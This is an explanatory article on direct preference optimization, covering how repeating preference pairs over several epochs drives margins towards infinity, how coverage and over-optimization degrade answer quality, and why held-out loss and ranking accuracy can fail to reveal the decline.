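# Repeating preference data and overfitting in direct preference optimization

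## What does direct preference optimization train on, and what counts as repeating the data?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A developer collects prompts, obtains two responses to each, and has a person or another model mark the better one. Training then shifts the model's probabilities towards the better response and away from the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That approach first trains a separate reward model to predict human choices, then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses.

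Producing comparisons takes money or computation, so developers often train on the same set several times. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, makes three passes by default. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used two for all its DPO experiments. Adding passes both repeats the data and lengthens training, so a study that changes only the number of passes can't separate the two effects.

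### One preference pair and its loss

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) builds pairs for a fictional company that wants a cheerful support assistant. In one, a customer asks when a gadget ordered last week will arrive. The chosen reply greets the customer as an "awesome friend" and asks, with several emojis, for the order number or email address. The rejected reply reads "Provide your order number for delivery status." Both replies ask for much the same thing, so the label records only a preference about tone.

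A language model gives a response a probability by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). The products are tiny, so practitioners work with their logarithms. Write p for the probability under the model in training, and q for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began. The log-ratio log(p/q) then measures how much more or less probable training has made a response. Multiplying it by a setting called β gives the response's implicit reward, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

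margin = β log[p(chosen) / q(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected) / q(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.

The word "reward" comes from DPO's derivation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. The exact solution gives each response the probability q × exp(reward/β) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(p/q) + β log Z. Estimating Z takes a lot of computation because it sums over every possible response, but DPO does not need it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a person prefers one response to another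 is σ of the difference between the two rewards. The β log Z term is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves σ(margin). The loss is therefore small when the model's implicit rewards give the recorded choice a high probability.

Some made-up numbers for the gadget pair illustrate one training step with β = 0.1. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios begin at zero. The changes in the second column are larger than a single real step would produce.

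| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| log p(chosen) | −80 | −79 |
| log p(rejected) | −20 | −21.5 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.10 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.15 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.576 |
| Gradient weight, σ(−margin) | 0.500 | 0.438 |

The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and the weight in the last row scales both changes. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly affects the next update less, but the weight never reaches zero. After the step, the curt reply is still far more probable than the cheerful one. The margin is positive anyway because it measures change from the reference model, not which reply the model would write. The margin would also be 0.25 if the log-probability of the chosen reply had fallen by 1 and that of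 the rejected reply by 3.5.

β sets how soon the pull fades. If the two log-ratios differ by 10, a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27, while a β of 1 gives a margin of 10 and a weight near zero. A small β therefore permits larger departures from the reference model. OpenAI describes a β around 1 as a sensible starting point and then sets 0.1 in its own worked example, which is also the usual default of Rafailov and colleagues and of Hugging Face.

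### What counts as showing the data again

An epoch is one full pass through the training pairs. Pair presentations are the total number of times the model is shown a pair, which equals the number of unique pairs multiplied by the number of epochs. OpenAI's example trains on 400 of its 500 pairs for two epochs in batches of eight, giving 800 presentations and 100 updates to the model.

Strictly speaking, repeating data means training on the same preference pair again. The prompt, both responses, the label and the reference probabilities stay the same, and only the model being trained has changed since the pair was last used. People also talk about reusing data in two looser senses, both of which supply something new.

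One way to reuse data is to pair different responses to the same prompt. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six possible pairs for each opening. A single epoch over those 150,000 pairs shows every opening six times and every continuation three times, but doesn't repeat any pair. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, pairs the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, giving up to four pairs per task. A "one-epoch" run can therefore include a good deal of reuse, and the number of unique pairs overstates the number of independent examples.

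A project can also keep the prompt and generate new responses, or keep the responses and collect a new label. *LookAlike* (2025), which trains a model to write plausible wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions, alternates SFT with DPO and rebuilds its preference pairs with the current model after each SFT phase. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separates offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, from online methods, which gather new comparisons during training. Regenerating the responses brings a project closer to an online method.

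Relabelling adds information even when the text stays the same. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that a single recorded choice can lead to the false inference that everyone would choose the same way, which would make the best margin infinite. Suppose ten people judge the pair and seven favour the cheerful reply. The loss averaged over their labels is then lowest where σ(margin) equals 0.7, at a margin of about 0.85. Training ten times on one person's label would keep pushing the margin up past that point.

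A new round of DPO can also differ from another epoch in its reference model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains on several preference objectives in turn, and each stage uses the model from the start of that stage as its reference. A developer who did this with old pairs would reset every margin to zero. A pair that had reached a margin of 3 would go from a gradient weight of 0.05 back to 0.5, ten times its weight in an ordinary second epoch. For evaluation, the paper measures margins against the fixed base model so that figures from different stages share a scale.

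### Overfitting and over-optimization

Overfitting is a growing gap between how well the model fits its training pairs and how well it fits held-out pairs. Over-optimization is a fall in the quality of the model's answers while its training objective still improves. Writers on DPO often use the terms interchangeably, but one can occur without the other.

*Zephyr* (2023) describes a seven-billion-parameter chat model that ranked every training pair correctly after one DPO epoch. Its developers interpreted this as strong overfitting, although perfect training accuracy alone doesn't show that accuracy is lower on held-out data. The model's benchmark results did not suffer, and the developers' strongest version was trained for three DPO epochs.

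Over-optimization was studied before DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second on its labels, and tracked the first model's scores as they optimized against the second. Optimizing too far against the second model can lower the first model's scores. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. With β set low, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the first epoch and then got worse. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so repetition cannot have caused it.

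A toy case from the same paper shows how this is possible. It has one prompt, three possible responses (A, B and C) and two contradictory labels, one placing A above B and the other B above A. The DPO loss is lowest when the model has shifted equally towards A and B. The model can satisfy that by putting half the probability on each or, in the limit, by putting all of it on C, which was never compared with anything. The loss constrains the relation between the responses in the data but not where the rest of the probability goes.

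### How researchers measure quality

The measures that take the least compute use the preference pairs themselves. Held-out loss is the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training, and ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Hugging Face's software logs both during a run. However, both measures score existing text, and the model might never produce anything like it.

To measure a win rate, researchers have the model answer a set of prompts and ask a judge, human or machine, whether each answer is better than a comparison answer. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the right measure. They require an evaluation to follow the recorded preferences and to weight responses by how often the model generates them, and they prove that only win rate, or a rescaled form of it, satisfies both conditions. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset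 fails the second. *ECHO* (2026) reports that across 17 DPO runs on Llama 2 models, runs with higher held-out ranking accuracy tended to produce answers that two outside reward models favoured less often over the base model's, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. The test used only one answer to each of 300 prompts, and a correlation across 17 runs does not identify a cause, but the result counts against choosing a model by ranking accuracy.

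Win rates depend on the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a rival method, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concision and 47% of the time when they did not. Without that request, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

DPO papers often use two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades answers to multi-turn questions on a ten-point scale. AlpacaEval reports a win rate against a fixed model's answers, and its second version adds a length-controlled win rate that corrects for judges' bias toward long replies. A checkpoint can improve on one benchmark and not the other, so a claim that another epoch helped is incomplete without the measure used.

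### Why more epochs is not the same as more repetition

With a fixed dataset and batch size, each extra epoch adds updates as well as repeats. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) makes this visible by listing steps beside epochs for a small language model: 1,910 updates after one DPO epoch and 9,550 after five. If the fifth checkpoint differs from the first, the cause may be the repeated pairs or the 7,640 further updates. Fresh pairs might have had the same effect. Three hypothetical runs in batches of eight separate the possibilities:

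| Run | Unique pairs | Epochs | Pair presentations | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 | 400 | 50 |
| B | 400 | 2 | 800 | 100 |
| C | 800 | 1 | 800 | 100 |

Comparing A with B shows whether to keep training on the pairs at hand. Only comparing B with C isolates the effect of repetition, because training is equally long in both and they differ in whether the second 400 presentations are old pairs or new ones.

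Most recipes lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over the planned length of the run, so adding epochs stretches the whole schedule. Under Hugging Face's defaults, it falls linearly from one millionth to zero over three epochs. At the end of the first epoch it is still two thirds of its peak, whereas in a run planned for one epoch it would have reached zero. The first-epoch checkpoint of a longer run is therefore not the model that a one-epoch run would have produced. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by training separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs, each with its own complete schedule.

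Even when each number of epochs gets a separate run, the comparison can be biased if the other settings suit one number best. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, found that three epochs worked best, but it had tuned the other settings for three epochs and kept them when testing one, two and four.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran the B-against-C comparison at scale for SFT. They compared runs with the same number of updates, up to 51,200, ranging from one pass over 51,200 worked solutions to many passes over a few hundred. Each combination had a fresh start and a full schedule. Repetition gave better results even though they chose the learning rate on the one-pass run, which if anything favoured new data. Because SFT has no rejected response or reference model, the result is less safe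 to apply to DPO than the experimental design is.

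## Why does the loss keep falling on pairs the model already ranks correctly?

A model ranks a pair correctly when the margin is above zero, but the DPO loss depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. The slope of the loss is −σ(−margin), the negative of the gradient weight. This slope is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always gives a lower loss. The table tracks a single pair with β = 0.1. The log-ratio gap is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, before multiplying by β.

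| Margin | Loss on the recorded label | Gradient weight | Log-ratio gap | Average loss if people split 70–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.356 | 0.299 | 8.5 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 20 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50 | 1.507 |

Raising the margin from 2 to 5 lowers the loss by only 0.12, but the log-ratio gap has to grow from 20 to 50. At a gap of 50, training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Small changes to each token's probability can add up to this over a long response. If both responses are 100 tokens long, multiplying the probability of every chosen token by 1.28 and dividing that of every rejected token by 1.28 would be enough.

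### A single label calls for an infinite margin

Suppose again that 70% of people would choose the cheerful reply about the gadget, so the best margin is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In general, if a share η of people prefer the first response, the best margin is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is infinite when η is 1 (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*). Most preference datasets record only one label per pair, which sets η to 1 for the labelled winner whatever the true split. In this example, the label records the minority choice 30% of the time, and the best margin in favour of the labelled winner, given the true split, is then about −0.85.

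As the margin grows from 0.85 to 5, the loss on the recorded label falls from 0.356 to 0.007. Over the same range, the average loss on freshly collected labels, shown in the last column of the table, rises from 0.611 to 1.507, more than twice what it was before training. The model still ranks the pair as most people would, but it has become far too confident. A margin of 5 amounts to predicting that 99.3% of people would choose the cheerful reply.

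A few more labels don't reliably solve this. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. Three independent labels would all favour that response 51% of the time, and the best margin for any unanimous sample is again infinite.

Still, a second independent label adds information that a second pass over the first label does not. An analyst who starts by treating every split from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate, after one label for the cheerful reply, that two thirds of people prefer it, which corresponds to a margin of 0.69. If a second person agrees, the estimate rises to three quarters and the margin to 1.10. If the second person disagrees, which happens 30% of the time when the true split is 70–30, the estimate returns to one half and the margin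 to zero. Rereading the first label gives the analyst no reason to change the estimate, but DPO increases the margin when it trains on that label again.

An idealized calculation shows roughly how quickly repeated passes increase the margin. It assumes a single pair in isolation, a constant learning rate, and a margin that grows at a rate proportional to the gradient weight. The training time needed to go from zero to a margin of m is then proportional to m + e^m − 1. Suppose one pass brings the margin to 0.85, the right value for a 70–30 split in the labels. Two passes would bring it to about 1.4, three to 1.8 and ten to 3.0. The average loss on fresh labels would rise from 0.61 after one pass to 0.64 after two and 0.69 after three, which is almost the same as before training. After ten passes it would be 0.95.

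Fitting a fixed set of labels more and more closely removes the margin's finite target, which training for just as long on new pairs would not do. On the first pass, each label is new to the model, so the expected gradient is that of the average over people's choices. Suppose the model gives the same margin m to every pair in a stream of similar new pairs. Seven in ten labels push m up with weight σ(−m), and three in ten push it down with weight σ(m). The two sides balance at a margin of about 0.85, where σ(m) is 0.7 and σ(−m) is 0.3. On a second pass over the same data, the labels have already influenced the model, so the gradient no longer represents the choices of people who were not asked.

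### Why β does not restore a limit

DPO inherits a penalty on KL divergence from reinforcement learning, and β sets its strength. One might expect the penalty to stop the margin from growing indefinitely. Azar and colleagues show why it does not when the preference is certain. For two responses, the exact solution of the penalized problem satisfies

p(rejected) / p(chosen) = [q(rejected) / q(chosen)] × exp(−reward difference / β)

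When the reward difference is 0.85, a β of 0.1 makes the rejected response about 4,800 times less probable relative to the chosen one, a β of 1 makes it 2.3 times less probable, and a β of 10 makes it only 1.09 times less probable. When the reward difference is infinite, the rejected response's relative probability is zero for every β. The objective still includes the penalty, but no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward difference.

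Azar and colleagues attribute this to DPO measuring preferences in log-odds. On that scale, an increase from 98.2% to 99.3% agreement counts as much as an increase from 50% to 73%. A small gain on a pair with nearly unanimous agreement therefore adds as much reward as a large gain on an evenly split pair.

The penalty becomes ineffective even when the labels contain no errors. If a program labels each pair by choosing the response it scores higher, it would give the same label every time. The observed 100% preference is then accurate, and an infinite margin correctly describes the labeller.

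Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from the same labels, so in principle its reward model should also learn infinite reward differences. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice developers regularize the reward model and it underfits, which keeps its rewards finite, so the KL penalty can counterbalance them. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this accidental protection. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss with a finite target for the margin. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it in their synthetic bandit experiment, where the model chooses among fixed actions instead of writing text.

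### Where the probability can go

An infinite margin requires the rejected response to become vanishingly improbable relative to the chosen one. It does not require the chosen response to be probable. Take a prompt with a chosen response A, a rejected response B and a third response, C, that appears nowhere in the data. The reference model gives A and B equal probability. The following two models both make A a billion times as probable as B:

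| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.99 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 0.999 |

With β = 0.1, both models have a margin of 2.07 and a loss of 0.119, even though Model 1 nearly always writes the preferred answer and Model 2 almost never does. Model 2's quality depends entirely on C, and the dataset contains no information about C.

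Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a model can drive the DPO loss to its minimum while putting nearly all its probability on text outside the training set, even text that nobody would want. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust the probability of each response separately. Under those conditions, for any β above zero, the loss approaches its minimum only if the log-ratio gap of every pair goes to infinity. This happens exactly when the probability of every rejected response falls to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability, however small.

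In the toy case with two contradictory labels, probability could also move to an unseen response, but Fisch and colleagues' result requires only one ordinary label per pair, which is closer to the datasets that developers use. They describe the outcome as an unusual kind of overfitting. An overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too closely, but this one might hardly ever produce the good examples in its training set.

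Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of over-optimization, explain geometrically why preference pairs don't fully determine the model's probabilities. They treat the model's log-probabilities as one long list of numbers, with an entry for every possible response to every possible prompt. Each preference pair constrains only the difference between two entries, and there are vastly more possible responses than pairs, so many different lists satisfy the same comparisons. For example, lowering both entries in a pair by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged but shifts probability to other responses. More passes over the pairs repeat the existing constraints without adding any on responses that appear in no pair.

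### Coverage, and why rare responses are dangerous

Responses that do appear in the data can also cause problems if they appear too rarely for their quality to be clear. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a problem of coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses coverage to distinguish over-optimization from ordinary overfitting. When a model has moved towards responses outside the dataset's coverage, the labels are not enough to determine how good those responses are.

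The coverage coefficient compares a model with the reference model that supplied the responses. It is the model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the model. The coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself and grows as a model concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely produced.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 49% of the time and C 1% of the time. A model that always writes A has a coefficient of 1/0.5, or 2, and one that always writes C has a coefficient of 1/0.01, or 100. If we draw 100 pairs of responses from the reference model and collect one label for each pair, only about two pairs will include C. Even if people prefer the alternative to C 60% of the time, C has a 16% chance of winning both comparisons. If it does, and A and B have each won some of their comparisons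 against each other, the DPO loss is lowest in the limit where the model always writes C.

A more cautious method would account for C's record resting on only two comparisons. In theory, the two kinds of method differ in how much data they need. Under single-policy concentrability, the number of pairs needed to match a particular model (a "policy" in reinforcement learning) depends on that model's own coefficient, which is 2 for the model that always writes A. Under all-policy concentrability, the number depends on the largest coefficient of any model that training could produce, which is 100 here. Other things equal, the second condition requires 50 times as many pairs, and the extra pairs are needed only to rule out an answer that was never a good candidate.

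Huang and colleagues place DPO in the all-policy category. The proof they cite, by Zhu and co-authors, covers a simplified class of models in which log-probabilities depend linearly on known features of the response. Because the proof concerns guarantees, it doesn't imply that every DPO run on poorly covered data will fail. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives an intuition for why the weaker guarantee applies. If two responses have almost equal estimated rewards, DPO favours the one with the slightly higher estimate, even when that estimate rests on much weaker evidence.

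Poor coverage can cause problems even when every reward is finite. Suppose all three responses are equally good, but the estimated reward of C is too high by 1. At β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies C's weight by e^10, about 22,000, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This raises C from 1% of answers to 99.6%. With β = 1, C would rise only to 2.7%, but the model would also be less able to move towards an answer that really was better. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which no β gives DPO a satisfactory compromise, and they propose a pessimistic method that penalizes poorly covered responses more heavily.

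The coverage argument helps to explain why Rafailov and colleagues saw win rates fall within the first epoch. A model can move towards responses that the data covers poorly before it has seen any pair twice. Repetition makes this worse because ten passes over the 100 pairs bring the model closer to the solution that fits the only two comparisons with C, without adding new ones. Another 100 pairs would add about two more comparisons with C, and the chance of C winning all four would be under 3%.

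### What slows the process in a real run

These results all describe the end point of unlimited training on a fixed dataset. Practical runs stop well short of it, and several features of training determine how close they get.

A pair's gradient weight shrinks as the model fits the pair better. At a margin of 5, the weight is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, and in the idealized calculation the margin takes 18 times as long to reach 5 as to reach 2. Fisch and colleagues also note that once rewards are large, making them larger barely reduces the loss. The slowdown is uneven across pairs. A pair that the model ranks against its label, with a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88, more than seven times that of a pair at +2. Later passes therefore concentrate on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Some of these are hard pairs from which it has more to learn, but others carry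 a mistaken or minority label that a developer would not want the model to fit. The slowdown also depends on the optimizer. Adam and its variants, which most language-model training uses, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if all gradients shrink together, the updates shrink by much less.

A small learning rate limits how much one update can change the model, but not how much many updates can change it in total. With the same peak rate and a linear decline to zero, a run planned for three epochs has three times the summed learning rate of a run planned for one. Fisch and colleagues used moderate settings in their summarization experiments. They trained on 30,000 pairs for 10,000 updates in batches of 16, or just over five passes, with a learning rate of one millionth, and used validation data to choose which checkpoint to keep. On a separate dataset of helpfulness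 comparisons, their DPO model beat the SFT model on 64.2% of prompts and lost on 34.8%, which would be unlikely if the model had put nearly all its probability on useless text.

Stopping early also restores much of β's influence, because a larger β lets the model reach the same margin with a smaller log-ratio gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that the KL divergence after one epoch depended clearly on β for both DPO and IPO. This is consistent with Azar and colleagues, who acknowledge early stopping as a form of regularization. Fisch and colleagues describe how β can slow the approach to a degenerate solution without changing where training would eventually end up. Rafailov and colleagues also found that IPO generally reached lower KL divergence than DPO at the same setting and was less prone to over-optimization, as the argument for a finite target predicts.

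However, training has to stop at the same point for every pair. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified model that scores a response from its word counts, ignoring word order. In that model, chosen responses that closely resemble their rejected counterparts lose probability faster than those that differ more. Stopping early enough to protect the similar pairs leaves others underfitted. It is also hard to know when to stop, and Barla and colleagues warn against using validation loss to decide.

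Fisch and colleagues' proof gives every response its own adjustable parameter, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update on the gadget pair also changes how the model answers other customers. This sharing can considerably limit how far the margins grow. If some customers' questions come with a label favouring cheerfulness and others with a label against it, the updates partly cancel, and the model can settle on a moderate preference even though each label alone would push the margin towards infinity. Sharing limits the margins less once the model learns to tell individual pairs apart. A model with billions of parameters and perhaps tens of thousands of training pairs has ample capacity to do so, and each further pass over the data gives it more training on the same pairs.

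Labels can also limit how far the margins grow when the same responses appear in several pairs. Suppose the data place A above B, B above C, and C above A. DPO gives each response one implicit reward, so the three margins must sum to zero. The average loss is lowest when all three margins are zero, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each pair. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove this kind of limit, because the limit comes from expressing preferences as differences between rewards. But if no response appears twice, the dataset contains no such cycles and its margins can grow without bound.

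Sharing parameters does not ensure that probability stays on responses in the data, either. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chose a path through a tree, picking one of three branches at each step. The data consisted of one preference between two paths. They first trained the network to imitate the preferred path, as in SFT, and then applied DPO. Substantial probability moved to paths outside the pair. The same happened with IPO, even though it sets a finite target for the margin.

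## How soon does overfitting begin, and do loss and accuracy reveal it?

In several DPO experiments, the model's answers started getting worse before it had seen any preference pair twice. Held-out loss, the usual measure of overfitting, can keep falling while the answers get worse and rise only once the pairs start to repeat.

### Answers can get worse within the first epoch

The clearest curves come from the 2024 over-optimization study by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained open Pythia research models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, a method whose loss falls to zero once the margin reaches 1. They tested seven values of β for each method and model size, for a total of 63 runs. Each run lasted one epoch, with four intermediate checkpoints. The models summarized 256 held-out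 posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one, presenting the two in random order.

In most runs with a low β, the win rate peaked in the first quarter of the epoch. The smaller models showed a similar pattern to the largest, and KL divergence kept rising as win rates fell. A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still increasing for the first 150.

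The timing is approximate because there were few checkpoints. A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could be due to chance. But chance would scatter the best checkpoints across the epoch, and in most of these runs the best checkpoint came near the start.

Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues fitted this with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models:

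win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where a and b are fitted constants. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality matters more than the exact formula. A model can move the same distance from the reference model in a short run with a small β or a longer run with a larger one. That distance may therefore be a better guide to when quality peaks than the fraction of an epoch completed.

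Model size also affected over-optimization. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference model than the larger ones and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. A smaller experiment with a different model (Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters) and different data (Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies) found similar trends for DPO and SLiC.

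The right stopping point won't always be a quarter of an epoch, because the number of pairs in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. OpenAI's example run had only 400 training pairs, so reaching 23,000 pair presentations would take about 57 epochs. Batch size and learning rate also affect how far the model moves per pair. The TL;DR result gives a developer with a small dataset no reason to expect a decline in the first epoch, but it doesn't rule one out by the tenth.

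Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found a decline in quality within one epoch, using much larger learning rates. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on datasets that included 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written responses. They measured quality by scoring answers to 433 prompts with a reward model and converting the difference from a competitor's score into a probability of winning. They also tracked the gap between the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, very large gaps sometimes coincided with a lower probability of winning, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 updates in batches of 32, about halfway through the epoch.

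### Overfitting to individual labels

During the first epoch, the training loss logged for each batch is in effect a held-out loss, because the software computes it before the model has trained on those pairs. This is only partly true if the same responses appear in several pairs. From the second epoch on, the logged loss also reflects what the model has memorized about each pair, so a sharp drop at the start of a new epoch is a sign of memorization. Only separate held-out pairs can then show whether the model is still learning anything that generalizes.

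Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B for five epochs on Anthropic's comparisons, with three random seeds each. Most runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch. Training loss then kept falling while validation loss rose, which is overfitting in the strict sense. The experiment had no matching run on five times as many fresh pairs, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of longer training. Still, validation loss began to rise just as the pairs began to repeat, which is when theory predicts that the training labels stop being equivalent to fresh ones.

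A more recent experiment followed the process for longer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on human preferences from a dataset called HelpSteer2. They flipped each training label with probability 0.2 and left the test labels alone. The runs lasted up to 16 epochs. Between epochs 4 and 8, plain DPO produced these averages over eight seeds:

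| | After 4 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training labels | 0.328 | 0.114 |
| Loss on held-out labels | 0.682 | 0.734 |
| Held-out ranking accuracy | 57.1% | 54.1% |

By epoch 8, held-out loss was above its starting value of 0.693, so the trained model's probabilities were worse on average than assigning 50% to every pair, although it still ranked slightly more than half of the pairs correctly.

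The training loss shows that memorization was well under way by epoch 4. A model that knew every original label but not which ones the researchers had flipped would do best by giving each original winner a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.500 on the training labels. Reaching 0.328 requires learning individual labels, including some of the flipped ones.

The added noise limits how far the result applies to ordinary data. If people would split 70–30 on a pair, flipping one label in five reduces the share of labels that match the majority preference to 62%. The model then has more false labels to fit on each pass than usual, so overfitting probably does more damage than it would with the original labels.

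The model's size is a separate limitation. The same model reached only 58.4% accuracy in shorter runs on HelpSteer2 for which Liu and colleagues describe no added flips, so noise alone does not explain why it ranked pairs so poorly. A larger model might learn more that carries over to new pairs, but it would also have more capacity to memorize, so its held-out loss could start rising earlier or later.

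The experiment also doesn't show when overfitting began, because the runs started from a model already trained with DPO on other pairs and the published curves start at epoch 4. It had no comparison with fresh pairs and did not measure answer quality. The paper's own method, which did not fit the individual labels that plain DPO used, kept held-out loss at 0.679 on the same schedule. This suggests that the number of updates alone did not cause the rise in held-out loss.

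### Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, and all the margins have the same size, positive for the correct pairs and negative for the others. As training continues, the margins grow but no pair changes sides:

| Size of the margins | Loss on each correct pair | Loss on each wrong pair | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 70% |
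| 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 70% |

As the margins grow in size from 0.5 to 3, the 70 correct pairs reduce the total loss by about 30, and the 30 wrong pairs increase it by about 62. The model has become more confident on both correct and wrong pairs, but a developer who watched only accuracy would see no change.

The rise in loss doesn't by itself mean that the answers are worse, because the loss also depends on β. With β = 0.1, margins of ±3 correspond to log-ratio gaps of ±30. If the developer recalculates the loss for the same model with β = 1/60, the margins shrink to ±0.5 and the mean loss returns to 0.62, although the model's answers haven't changed. Comparing held-out losses between runs with different β values is therefore misleading.

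However, a gap of 30 means the model has moved much further from its reference model than a gap of 5 would, which is a reason to check the answers. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, accuracy also fell, so growing confidence was only part of the problem. On net, about three in every 100 held-out pairs went from correctly to incorrectly ranked.

### Ranking accuracy as a predictor of quality

Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with ranking accuracy and loss. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict which wrote better summaries. The results for loss were similar. In pretraining and SFT, by contrast, a lower loss usually means a better model.

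Noise in the win rates could hide a weak relationship, but it is less likely to explain one that reverses during training, as Chen and colleagues found. Their "ranking accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without any comparison with the reference model. "Raw ranking accuracy" is a clearer name, since the measure can disagree with the margin, as it did for the gadget pair.

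One study followed Pythia 2.8B from the start of DPO to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At each stage, a GPT-4 judge compared the model's answers with the reference model's on 500 training prompts. At first, raw ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still declining. The common practice of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would therefore have selected a model whose win rate had already fallen from its peak. This was one model on one dataset, but it shows that held-out loss can fail to reveal a decline in win rate.

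*ECHO*'s 17 runs, which used margin-based accuracy, also point away from ranking accuracy as a way to choose a model.

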